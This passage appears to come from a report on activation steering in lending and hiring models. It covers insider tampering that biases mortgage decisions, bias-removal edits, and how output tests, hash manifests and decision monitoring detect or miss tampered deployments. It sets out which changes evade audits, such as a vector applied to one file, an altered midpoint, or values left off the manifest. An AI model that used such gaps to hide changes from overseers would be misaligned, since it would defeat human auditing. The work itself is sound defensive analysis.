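A vector worth 1% of the activations, multiplied by 40, changes them by 40% of their size. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers started their search at a similar level, 0.4 of the typical activation size, which they found a good compromise between a visible effect and coherent output. But the added vector is 40 times the average difference that a name makes in Gemma, far more than any ordinary change of name would produce. The experiment therefore shows what someone with access to the activations can do, but is little evidence of how the unsteered model would treat any real applicant.

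Steering a model too strongly also makes it incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B model gave 313 coherent answers out of 313 at a steering strength of 1, 63 at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5. These strengths apply to that model and its vectors, and are not comparable with the 40 used on Gemma. A forced choice between A and B would hide this failure, because the model has to give a letter even when it can no longer write a sentence.

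Steering can also make a model stop committing to an answer without changing what it prefers. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested steered models on a standard bias test that includes an "unknown" option. After steering, the models switched to "unknown" on about a fifth of 1,500 questions that had a definite answer. Gemma had no such option in the mortgage test, so even if steering had left it unable to assess the file, its answer would still have been recorded as an approval or a refusal.

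Tripathy and Buckmann partly checked for this by measuring how much probability the model gave to A and B together before the software blocked everything else. A low total means that the model would probably have written something else. They report no such collapse for Gemma. The check cannot rule out a subtler failure, in which the model answers B with full confidence because the steering has overridden the effect of the applicant's good credit score.

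They also ran a placebo test, using difference vectors built from pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. These flipped far fewer approvals, so the larger effect depends on the names coming from different groups. But the placebo vectors were shorter, and at the same strength a shorter vector gives a smaller push. A fairer placebo would have the same length as the real vector and point in a random direction. Li and colleagues used one, and it barely moved their bias measure, from 0.509 to 0.510, while the real direction moved it to 0.430. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, compared each of its vectors with ten random ones at the same strength. Without such a control, it is hard to say how much of the change in Gemma's decisions came from the direction of the push and how much from its size.

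This is a serious gap in the case that Gemma has a hidden racial bias. It matters less for insider risk, since the applicant loses the mortgage either way, but it could matter for detection. A vector that works by damaging the model would probably also degrade its written reasons and document summaries, which staff read.

### Refusals but not approvals

The researchers planned four steering tests, two on approved applications and two on denied ones. The results in Gemma were lopsided.

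| Applications | Direction of push | Flip sought | Result in Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-named, approved | Towards the Black-named average | Approval to refusal | Nearly all flipped at layers 18 to 24, strength 40 |
| Black-named, approved | Towards the White-named average | Approval to refusal | Unclear |
| White-named, denied | Towards the Black-named average | Refusal to approval | No significant effect |
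| Black-named, denied | Towards the White-named average | Refusal to approval | Much weaker than the effect on White-named approvals |

Gemma did not behave like the toy model from earlier, in which reversing the vector raises every margin by exactly as much as adding it lowers them. An insider could have used this vector to get applications refused, but could not have relied on it to get a friend's application approved. A vector built to get applications approved might work better, since this one captures only the difference between two sets of names.

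Tripathy and Buckmann argue that training taught Gemma to suppress the signal more thoroughly in one direction than in the other, but there are more mundane explanations. Gemma refused about two-thirds of the sample, so steering that garbled the file might simply have returned it to its usual answer. The denied applicants may also have started much further from the cut-off than the approved ones, so the same amount of steering would not move them across it.

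Testing the approved applications with Black-associated names would help to decide between these explanations. If a push in the opposite direction also turned those approvals into refusals, damage would be the more likely cause. According to the paper's introduction, reversing both the group and the direction works markedly less well, which favours the authors' explanation. But the results section describes the test on refused applications with Black-associated names twice and never describes the test on approved ones.

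The pattern differed in other models. Qwen2.5-14B also passed the names audit and had a difference vector that grew with depth, but steering worked best on its decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers than in Gemma. A defender who relied on the Gemma results would have watched the wrong layers in Qwen and misjudged which group was more exposed.

Steering did not reliably flip Llama-3.1-8B's decisions. At the layers where it had any effect, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model was no longer really answering the question. The researchers suspect that Llama is too small, and they caution against concluding that it resists steering. Size seems a weak explanation, because Wu and colleagues steered simple concepts, such as cities and animals, in models with as few as 0.6 billion weights. Wu and colleagues also found that the effect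 of steering rises with strength, peaks, and then declines as the output degrades, so the strengths that suited Gemma may have been past the peak for Llama.

### No single feature for race

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for a single feature that represents race, which an auditor could monitor. They used sparse autoencoders that Google had published for Gemma, at four layers, and ranked the features by how much they differed between the two groups of names after accounting for the credit information. The top-ranked features had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or autoencoders with about 16,000 features each may be too coarse to isolate it.

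A monitor that raises an alarm only when a "race" feature is active could therefore miss this kind of steering. But the search covered unsteered activations, in which the names account for about 1% of the stream. A monitor for unusual activations of any kind might detect a push 40 times larger, though the experiment did not test this.

### Auditing the model after the change

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough. For insider risk, their experiment supports this conclusion about audits done before the change. Gemma passed, but later, with the same weights, it refused applicants it had approved. The approval of Two Sigma's code likewise became out of date once somebody changed the parameters.

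The researchers never ran the full matched-pair audit on a steered model, so the paper does not show that one would pass. The result would depend on which applications the vector was applied to and how it affected each group. If it turned nearly every approval into a refusal regardless of the applicant's name, the two answers in each pair would still match and the model would pass. But the lender's approval rate would fall from 27% to almost zero, which would prompt questions. If the vector affected one group more than the other, the answers within some pairs would start to differ.

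An audit of 1,500 pairs would detect a fairly small disagreement. Before steering, Gemma approved both applicants in 397 pairs. If steering changed 11 of those, fewer than 3%, so that Gemma refused only the Black-named applicant, the number of pairs with that outcome would rise from 12 to 23. The number in which it refused only the White-named applicant would stay at 10, and the p-value would drop from 0.83 to about 0.035. One such result would be a reason to repeat the test, not proof of tampering, but steering on the scale of the Gemma experiment, applied to one group, would leave no doubt.

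Cook and Kazinnik's experiments provide direct evidence that such an audit can detect the effects of steering. They tried to close the racial gap in interest rates by applying a steering vector to only one group's applications. In Mistral-7B, the average gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9, and the number of pairs with different rates fell from 52 to 19 out of 197. The same measurement should also detect a vector that increases bias.

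Tripathy and Buckmann also found that reworded prompts and a very small adapter could make Gemma biased. They measured the bias by comparing approvals for White-named and Black-named versions of the same applications, so a matched-pair audit of the altered model would have revealed the stronger cases.

A lender would therefore have a good chance of catching sustained steering against a group if it repeated the audit on the live system, with whatever settings were active at the time. An audit of a clean test copy would not reveal the steering, and even a live audit would miss a vector that somebody switched on for a single file. Output tests also depend on someone thinking to vary the right attribute.

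### From the experiment to a working lender

The mortgage files were simpler than real ones. Each was a short form with no free text, although lenders are most likely to use a language model for free text. The researchers drew incomes between $40,000 and $150,000 and loans between $200,000 and $1 million at random, so some applicants may have asked to borrow 25 times their annual income. Cook and Kazinnik, by contrast, simulated applicants to match the pattern of real mortgage applications. An unrealistic mix of files may change how many applicants are near the cut-off, where steering changes decisions most easily.

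The steering sample was small, but this matters less because the effect was so large. If all 32 approvals flip, the data are still compatible with up to about 9% of similar applications staying approved. A bigger concern is that the researchers tried many combinations of layer and strength on the same 100 pairs, and do not say whether they also used those pairs to build the vector. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on one set of examples and measuring the effect on another.

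All three models were mid-sized, with 8 to 14 billion weights. An institution might well run a larger one, but that would probably not protect it. Wu and colleagues found that steering still worked in models with 70 billion weights or more, though they steered concepts such as Paris rather than credit decisions.

Tripathy and Buckmann propose testing models at two levels. Auditors would continue to compare outputs, and regulators could also require vendors to add demographic difference vectors at the most sensitive layers and show that the model's decisions don't change. This internal test is similar to the method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026). It could not replace the output test. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products or content, steering made the models' internal representations less sensitive to gender without a matching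 change in their recommendations.

A further weakness of the proposal is that a model can fail the internal test with no insider involved. Gemma would fail as Google released it, and most models might too if the tester steered them strongly enough. A failure would give a lender reason to guard its steering settings closely, but the lender would have to examine the deployment itself to learn whether someone had already changed them.

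## Hiring: steering used to remove and to measure bias

The mortgage experiment used steering to create bias, but other researchers have used it to remove bias from hiring decisions and to measure how much a decision depends on race or gender.

### Realistic prompts bring the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen 111 real résumés for IT jobs. They varied the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B).

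With a bare prompt, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. Mistral's gap grew to nearly 12 points, and the commercial models' gaps grew to between 6 and 9. With some individual wordings of the anti-bias instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Meta's page included some language about diversity, but the commercial models' gaps were about as large without it.

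A selective quota had a similar effect. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the gap caused by Meta's description largely disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signals of race and gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. It recommended Tamika Williams for an interview, citing long experience and transferable skills. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to suspect bias. Nobody had steered the model, so the test does not show what reasons a steered model would give.

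### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks corrected the open-weight models with affine concept editing, which shifts the model's activations by a different amount for each application, so that all of them end up at the same neutral point along a chosen direction. Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every application.

The researchers found the directions with short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, not with résumés. At each layer they averaged the activations for the two groups, which gives the vectors r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary a lot anyway count for less. Then they rescaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction u. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups:

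b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as in the toy loan decision. It measures how far a vector reaches along u. While the model runs, the software replaces the activations h with

h' = h − (h·u − b)u

The term in brackets is the distance between this application and the neutral point, and the edit removes exactly that distance. The software makes one such correction for race and another for gender at every layer and every token.

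Suppose u = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the two groups' averages lie at 3 and 1 along it, so b = 2. Two copies of a résumé with different names produce the activations (2, 1.8, 2.4) and (2, 0.6, 0.8), which also lie at 3 and 1. The edit subtracts u from one and adds u to the other:

(2, 1.8, 2.4) − (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.2, 1.6)

(2, 0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.2, 1.6)

The two copies are now identical, so the rest of the model must process them the same way. The first number, which might carry information about work experience, has not changed.

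A simpler edit would set the position along u to zero instead of to b. In early trials this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, probably because zero is far from where their activations normally lie.

### Gaps and interview rates after the edit

The table gives the results with Meta's description in the prompt, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. The gaps are in percentage points and favour Black candidates unless marked otherwise.

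| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 0.6 (favours White) | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 (favours White) | 79.6% | 79.3% |

The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a mostly White university. In the two most affected models, the gap fell from 7.6 points to about 1 and 2 points, now in favour of the mostly White universities. Across all their tests, Karvonen and Marks report remaining gaps below 2.5 points when averaged over the four instructions. With one of those instructions, however, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

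The last two columns show that the edit also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient with both groups. Its interview rate rose from 48.3% to 66.9% for White candidates and from 58.6% to 67.1% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, where the rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the rate for White candidates, but not Gemma's rise in both rates. The edit also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for Mistral.

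An employer that switched on such an edit would therefore have to recheck its overall standards as well as its fairness. A monitor that compares interview rates with those from before the edit would flag an authorised change, so the institution needs a new baseline measured with the approved edit running.

### Steering as an audit method

A matched-pair audit changes the text of an application. The method in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, by researchers at the University of Virginia, leaves the text alone and changes the concept inside the model. To test a credit model for gender bias, the auditors remove any explicit mention of gender from the applications. They move the activations to a neutral point along a gender direction, much as affine editing does, and then steer away from it:

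h' = h₀ + λv

Here h₀ is the neutralised version of the activations, v is the gender vector, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The auditors record the model's output at each step and fit a straight line through the results. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender. If the predicted chance of bad credit fell from 30% at λ = −1 to 20% at λ = 1, the slope would be −5 points per unit. A model passes if its slope is close enough to zero, by a threshold the auditors have to set beforehand.

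They scale v so that the range from −1 to 1 matches the range of gender signal the model shows on ordinary text. This answers one objection to the mortgage experiment, that its push was 40 times the average difference a name made.

The researchers tried the method on four simulated tasks, none of them hiring, with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The models judged a defendant from a line of speech in African American or mainstream English, rated loan applicants' credit risk, decided on university admissions and answered medical exam questions. Both methods found little bias in most of the admissions and medical tests, so steering does not find bias in every test.

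In credit scoring, when the researchers changed the stated gender in the text, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit differed by only 0.7 points, but steering gave a slope of 5.1, with men rated as the worse risks. To test whether the larger effect could appear without steering, the researchers inserted first names instead of stating a gender. With names that are almost exclusively male or female, the gap rose to 4.3 points. The steering test had detected a dependence on gender that real applications could trigger and that the original input test had missed.

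The evidence is weaker for the most striking result. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. Steering towards the Black racial concept gave a slope of nearly 20 points. But a race vector built from another data set gave a slope of only 4.6, and stating the defendant's race in the prompt produced a gap of almost 15 points in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that the two vectors gave different slopes because they came from different layers and had different scales. Whatever the reason, the sensitivity score depends on the vector as well as the model.

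Strong steering can damage a model, but the damage seems to have been small here. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in credit predictions came from each of the other facts, such as credit history and savings. Steering changed each share by at most 0.01, while inserting names changed them by up to 0.07.

An institution could also use this method defensively, by recording a model's sensitivity at approval and measuring it again later. An unexplained change would be a reason to investigate. But the auditor needs to write to the model's activations, which is the same access an insider would abuse. If the institution runs the test on the live system, it has to make sure it removes the test vectors afterward.

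### Unmodified models as a baseline

An institution can recognise an insider's change only if it knows how the unaltered model behaves. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the 2026 hiring audits, suggests that the average gaps in newer models are small. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings, with a Black-associated name on one profile in each pair and a White-associated name on the other. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by 0.37 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap for race or gender.

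The gender results followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. The gaps run in the same directions as those Karvonen and Marks found, but most are much smaller, perhaps because the prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture.

An audit this large would clearly detect an insider's 2-point shift in the racial gap, because its 95% confidence intervals for race extend only 0.2 to 0.5 points on either side. It would be harder to tell what caused the shift. OpenAI's gap moved by 2.7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and adding Meta's culture page to the prompt moved Mistral's by more than 9, so a routine model upgrade or a new paragraph from human resources could look just like tampering. The institution would have to measure its baseline with its own model and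 prompt, and repeat the measurement whenever it changed either.

The direction of the gap also depends on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, had favoured women for callbacks in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

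The comparison is not exact, because the male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues held the wording fixed and asked the models to act as ordinary recruiters, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models, but not in GPT-4o-mini. Racial gaps varied more across models. In that role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. An employer that monitored only interview decisions could miss a bias in pay, whether it came from the model or from an insider.

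Small average gaps can also hide many inconsistent decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two profiles different answers in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), but these differences nearly cancelled out, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black one. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the same pattern in four recent open-weight models with Indian names. It detected no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Yet for one IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction.

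Unsteered models make many odd decisions, so a single one is almost worthless as evidence of steering. This helps an insider who wants to favour or harm one person.

Logging scores as well as decisions would make smaller changes visible. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave the candidate fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. Steering could likewise lower many scores before it changed any decisions.

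### Authorised steering in production

An employer that ran Mistral with a prompt like the one about Meta would have a strong case for using the edit, which nearly eliminated a gap of 11.6 points with little loss of general ability. Legal pressure adds to that case. Workday, a large supplier of screening software, faces a class action over alleged bias, as Gao and colleagues note. The rule has to allow the approved edit and no other, because a ban on all steering would force such an employer to keep the biased version. The employer also has to be able to check that only the approved edit is running.

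The right vector can still run at the wrong strength. Adding a multiplier m to the affine edit gives

h' = h − m(h·u − b)u

Setting m = 1 gives the approved correction, and m = 0 switches it off. At m = 2, the two copies of the résumé in the example swap places, from 3 to 1 and from 1 to 3. If the model favoured one group before, it now favours the other. At m = −1, the copies move to 4 and 0, twice as far apart as at the start. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same relationship for a simpler edit without a midpoint, in which a multiplier of 1 removes a concept and 2 replaces it with its opposite.

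A matched-pair audit of the live system should expose a wrong multiplier, because the gap between groups would return or reverse. A changed midpoint would be harder to detect. If the midpoint b were 3 instead of 2, both copies of the résumé would end up at 3 and still receive the same decision. The system would pass the audit, although the interview rate could have changed for everyone.

The direction itself also needs checking, because a label such as "race vector" does not establish what the vector represents. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing*, race vectors built from two data sets for the same model had cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction). A vector with a reassuring label could also represent something else entirely, such as whether people describe themselves as experts or novices. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a vector from such self-descriptions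 in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* and tested it on IT résumés. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of the candidates without steering, 74.6% when the researchers added the vector and 24.8% when they subtracted it.

That result is also relevant to the insider who wants to help a friend. The vector in the mortgage experiment turned approvals into refusals but had little effect in the other direction. The expertise vector worked in both directions in Gemma-2-2B, but not in Gemma-2-9B, where the hiring rate stayed at 78.4% when Fuentes and Mueller added the vector and fell to 52.7% when they subtracted it.

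An approval should therefore identify the exact vector, its multiplier and midpoint, and the layers and requests it applies to. The institution must then confirm that the running system uses those values, for example by signing the steering file and recording its hash with each decision. The review should cover more than fairness, since *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) reports that steering even with benign features can weaken a model's safeguards against harmful requests.

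Some institutions could avoid part of this work by building the edit into the model's weights. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that this is possible when such edits apply to the output of particular layers. The hash of the weight files would then cover the correction, and the institution could forbid any further steering while the model runs.

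## Can output tests reveal a changed deployment? The DIB-Bench study

An institution that has approved a model, with or without an authorised steering edit, needs a way to tell whether the live system is still the approved one. An obvious check is to grade its answers to test questions. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, measured how often this check misses a change. They tampered with deployments and had several kinds of evaluator grade the outputs. The evaluators accepted most of them.

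### Six kinds of tampering

DIB-Bench (short for deployment-integrity blindness) has 120 invented tasks, such as answering factual questions, applying a policy, choosing a tool and refusing to reveal a secret. The researchers ran the tasks on a clean deployment and on six tampered ones, each with a single component changed. They did this for each combination of three model pairs and three random seeds, which makes 120 × 7 × 9 = 7,560 scored examples.

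The simplest evaluator applied fixed rules to the text of each answer. The other two were language models: Qwen3-8B, which the researchers ran themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The table shows the share of outputs each evaluator accepted.

| Deployment | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Different model | 95.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% |
| Altered system prompt | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
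| Altered tool descriptions | 92.7% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Altered document retrieval | 89.0% | 87.7% | 94.6% |
| Altered supporting software | 97.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Answers altered after the model wrote them | 61.9% | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Average of the six tampered systems | 88.6% | 89.3% | 94.1% |

Average acceptance of tampered systems rose from 88.6% with fixed rules to 94.1% with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Su and colleagues attribute the rise to a more capable judge being better at recognising correct answers, which the tampered systems mostly still gave.

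The headline comparison somewhat understates the judges' performance, because they also accepted the clean system more often than the fixed rules did. The gap between clean and tampered acceptance rates was 9.0 percentage points with fixed rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. By that measure, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than the rules and GPT-5-nano did worse. GPT-5-nano is also a small 2025 model that the researchers ran with minimal reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about the best judges available in late 2026.

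Asking the judge to be suspicious did not help. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to flag signs that a system had departed from its declared policy, it flagged clean outputs slightly more often (54.0%) than those produced with an altered prompt (52.6%) or altered supporting software (51.2%).

The tests worked better when they happened to cover the behaviour that had changed. When answers were altered after the model wrote them, the fixed rules accepted none of the outputs on tasks about secrets and 44% on policy tasks. Altered tool descriptions lowered acceptance to 64% on tool-selection tasks but left it close to 100% on most others. For biased lending, the relevant test is a matched-pair audit. A model steered against one group of applicants could easily pass a general test of accuracy or helpfulness.

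DIB-Bench tests whether outputs are acceptable, but an institution can more usefully test whether they have changed. Under the strictest rules, all six tampered systems scored below a pass mark of 90%, but so did the clean one, at 85.4%. A lender that had recorded the clean system's score could instead compare later scores with it. It should look for rises as well as falls, because in one pair of models the unauthorised substitute scored 100% and the declared model 92.8%.

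### A limit on every output test

Some changes are undetectable for any evaluator that has only outputs to work with, however capable it is. Su and colleagues prove this using the average output shift:

ε = average over test inputs x of TV(A(x), B(x))

Here A(x) and B(x) are the clean and tampered systems' probability distributions over answers to input x. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to the same set of answers. If each system always answers a given input the same way, ε is the share of inputs on which the two systems disagree.

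Take any test that examines N randomly drawn inputs with their outputs and then either raises an alarm or does not. Its advantage is the difference between its alarm rates on the tampered and clean systems, and the theorem limits this:

|P(alarm if tampered) − P(alarm if clean)| ≤ Nε

Each sample can add at most ε to the difference, so N samples can add at most N times as much. Suppose an insider's change alters one decision in a thousand (ε = 0.001) and an auditor examines 100 decisions:

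100 × 0.001 = 0.1

If a tampered system alters one decision in 1,000, a test that samples 100 decisions and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean systems can detect the tampering at most 15% of the time. Even an auditor who could recognise every altered decision would have only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of finding one in the sample. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3,000 decisions.

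Usually nobody can recognise an altered decision on sight, so the auditor has to compare how often certain outputs occur. The second half of the theorem guarantees that, for any shift above zero, some test of this kind will succeed with an error of at most δ if

N ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, that is about 7.4 million samples in the worst case. Many changes would take far fewer to detect.

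If ε is zero, the advantage is also zero for any number of samples. Both systems give the same answers to the tested inputs with the same probabilities, so the auditor's records follow the same distribution whichever system produced them, and even a better judge could not use them to tell the systems apart. The systems may still behave differently on untested inputs. In the study, a change that took effect only under a particular condition left at least 96.6% of ordinary test decisions unchanged, but produced harmful outputs in 48% to 100% of the cases that met the condition, depending on the model.

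For one model, the match on ordinary tests was 100%, which Su and colleagues treat as a shift of exactly zero. A finite test cannot establish this. If 120 decisions all match, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 2.5%. Output tests can still miss a real change, though, because a lender cannot test every input. If an insider steers the model for only one file, the shift is zero on all the others.

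Accidental faults can escape tests in the same way. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 26, 2026 change to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed the bug, partly because it affected only those sessions. In April, after weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, the company added a prompt instruction to shorten answers. Broader evaluations later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Users' complaints had prompted the investigation, but Anthropic says they were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

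### Inputs chosen for their sensitivity

The theorem applies to a fixed set of test inputs, but an auditor can choose inputs on which even a small change produces a large shift. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. They averaged the probabilities of the possible tokens, because these fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, and compared the averages with earlier ones. This method detected a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

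The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed a change, although two replied that they could not share details. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing model substitution, also found that token probabilities give stronger guarantees than tests on the output text alone.

Many services return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for these services that uses inputs for which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model normally returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, but a very small change to the model makes it settle on one. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting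 company Together AI that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

A lender could adapt this idea by keeping a set of test applications with approval margins close to zero, since steering flipped those first in the toy loan model. Neither team tested steering, but a vector active on every request should change token probabilities, so both methods would probably detect it. A vector that the serving code adds only to certain loan files would not affect a test prompt such as "x". Both methods also react to harmless changes in hardware and software, so an alarm does not identify the cause.

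*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with changes that affect only some requests. An auditor runs a copy of the declared model, calculates how unlikely each returned text is under that model, and counts the extreme cases. In simulated audits of 200 requests, with a different model answering about 10% of them, the method raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one of the other three.

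The alarm threshold has to be high because honest providers also use different settings, which make their text look unusual. Two earlier tests, calibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, never detected the 10% substitution. Steered lending decisions might be even harder to catch this way, because a one-word refusal has none of the traces of style that a different model leaves in a paragraph, and it is an ordinary answer for the approved model too.

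### Comparing a manifest of hashes

Su and colleagues recommend checking the deployment's components instead of testing its outputs. The institution keeps a manifest, a list of the components with a cryptographic hash of each, and compares it with hashes taken from the running system. This can detect a change even when ε is zero. It also identifies which component changed, which a test score cannot do.

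In the main study, the comparison flagged every tampered deployment and passed every clean one. This result follows from the design, because the researchers tampered only with components on the list. They ran further tests to find the method's limits.

The comparison is limited to the components listed in the manifest. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, a third of the outputs changed. Changing the template that formats conversations altered 77.5% of them. All the hashes still matched because neither component was on the manifest.

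The comparison also flags harmless changes. A reworded prompt and a minor software update each produced a mismatch, although every decision stayed the same, so someone has to review each mismatch. If a bank updated its software every week, its staff would soon learn to ignore mismatches unless the bank issued a new manifest with each approved update.

The study did not test activation steering, but a steering setting left off the manifest would pass the check as the temperature did. A hash of the serving software would reveal a hook that an engineer added to the code, but not a new value of α that approved code reads from a database while it runs. Two Sigma's parameters were in such a database. The manifest would have to cover every steering value named in the approval. If the institution has approved no steering, the manifest should record that, so that any active vector counts as a mismatch.

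The comparison also depends on the hashes being genuine. Su and colleagues did not test an insider who could forge the manifest. Cryptographic signing and hardware attestation address this threat.

### Monitoring real decisions

A lender can also monitor its actual decisions, for instance by comparing approval rates before and after a certain date. This covers every component, listed or not, but it takes a lot of data. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number needed in each of two groups:

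n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so one test in 20 gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real change of the assumed size four times out of five.

Gemma approved about 27% of applications in the mortgage experiment. If steering lowered that to 25%, the calculation would be

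7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1875) / 0.0004 ≈ 7,540

and if steering lowered it to 22%,

7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1716) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,156

So to detect the smaller fall, the lender needs about 7,500 applications from before the change and another 7,500 from after it, but only about 1,150 from each period to detect the larger one. A lender with a very long record already knows its earlier rate almost exactly, so it could detect the smaller fall with about 3,800 new applications.

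Many lenders would take years to receive 7,500 applications. US lenders received 13.5 million mortgage applications in 2025, according to NCRC (2026), a fair-lending group. FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, reports that 4,782 institutions filed mortgage data for that year, which gives an average of about 2,800 applications per lender. At that rate, 7,500 applications would take two years and eight months to arrive, and 1,150 would take about five months. The largest lenders would receive them much sooner.

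Checking more often is not enough, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. A lender that ran an independent test every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update their estimate of bias after every event. Some of them have error limits that hold at all times simultaneously, which suits a lender that looks at the results continuously. Their margin of error at any one time is wider, so a small bias takes longer to confirm.

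### Changes in who applies

The formula assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same before and after the date in question. Suppose a lender approves 40% of its stronger applicants and 14% of its weaker ones, and half the applicants are in each group. Its overall approval rate is 27%. If the share of weaker applicants grows to 58%, the rate falls to about 25%, even though the model treats everyone as before.

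Real shifts can be larger than this. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analysed more than 30 million US home-purchase loan applications. Denial rates rose from 12.2% to 15.7% as interest rates climbed in 2022 and 2023, mainly because applicants' debts grew relative to their incomes. That 3.5-point rise would mask a 2-point effect from steering. If the applicant pool improved instead, the overall denial rate could stay steady and hide steering altogether.

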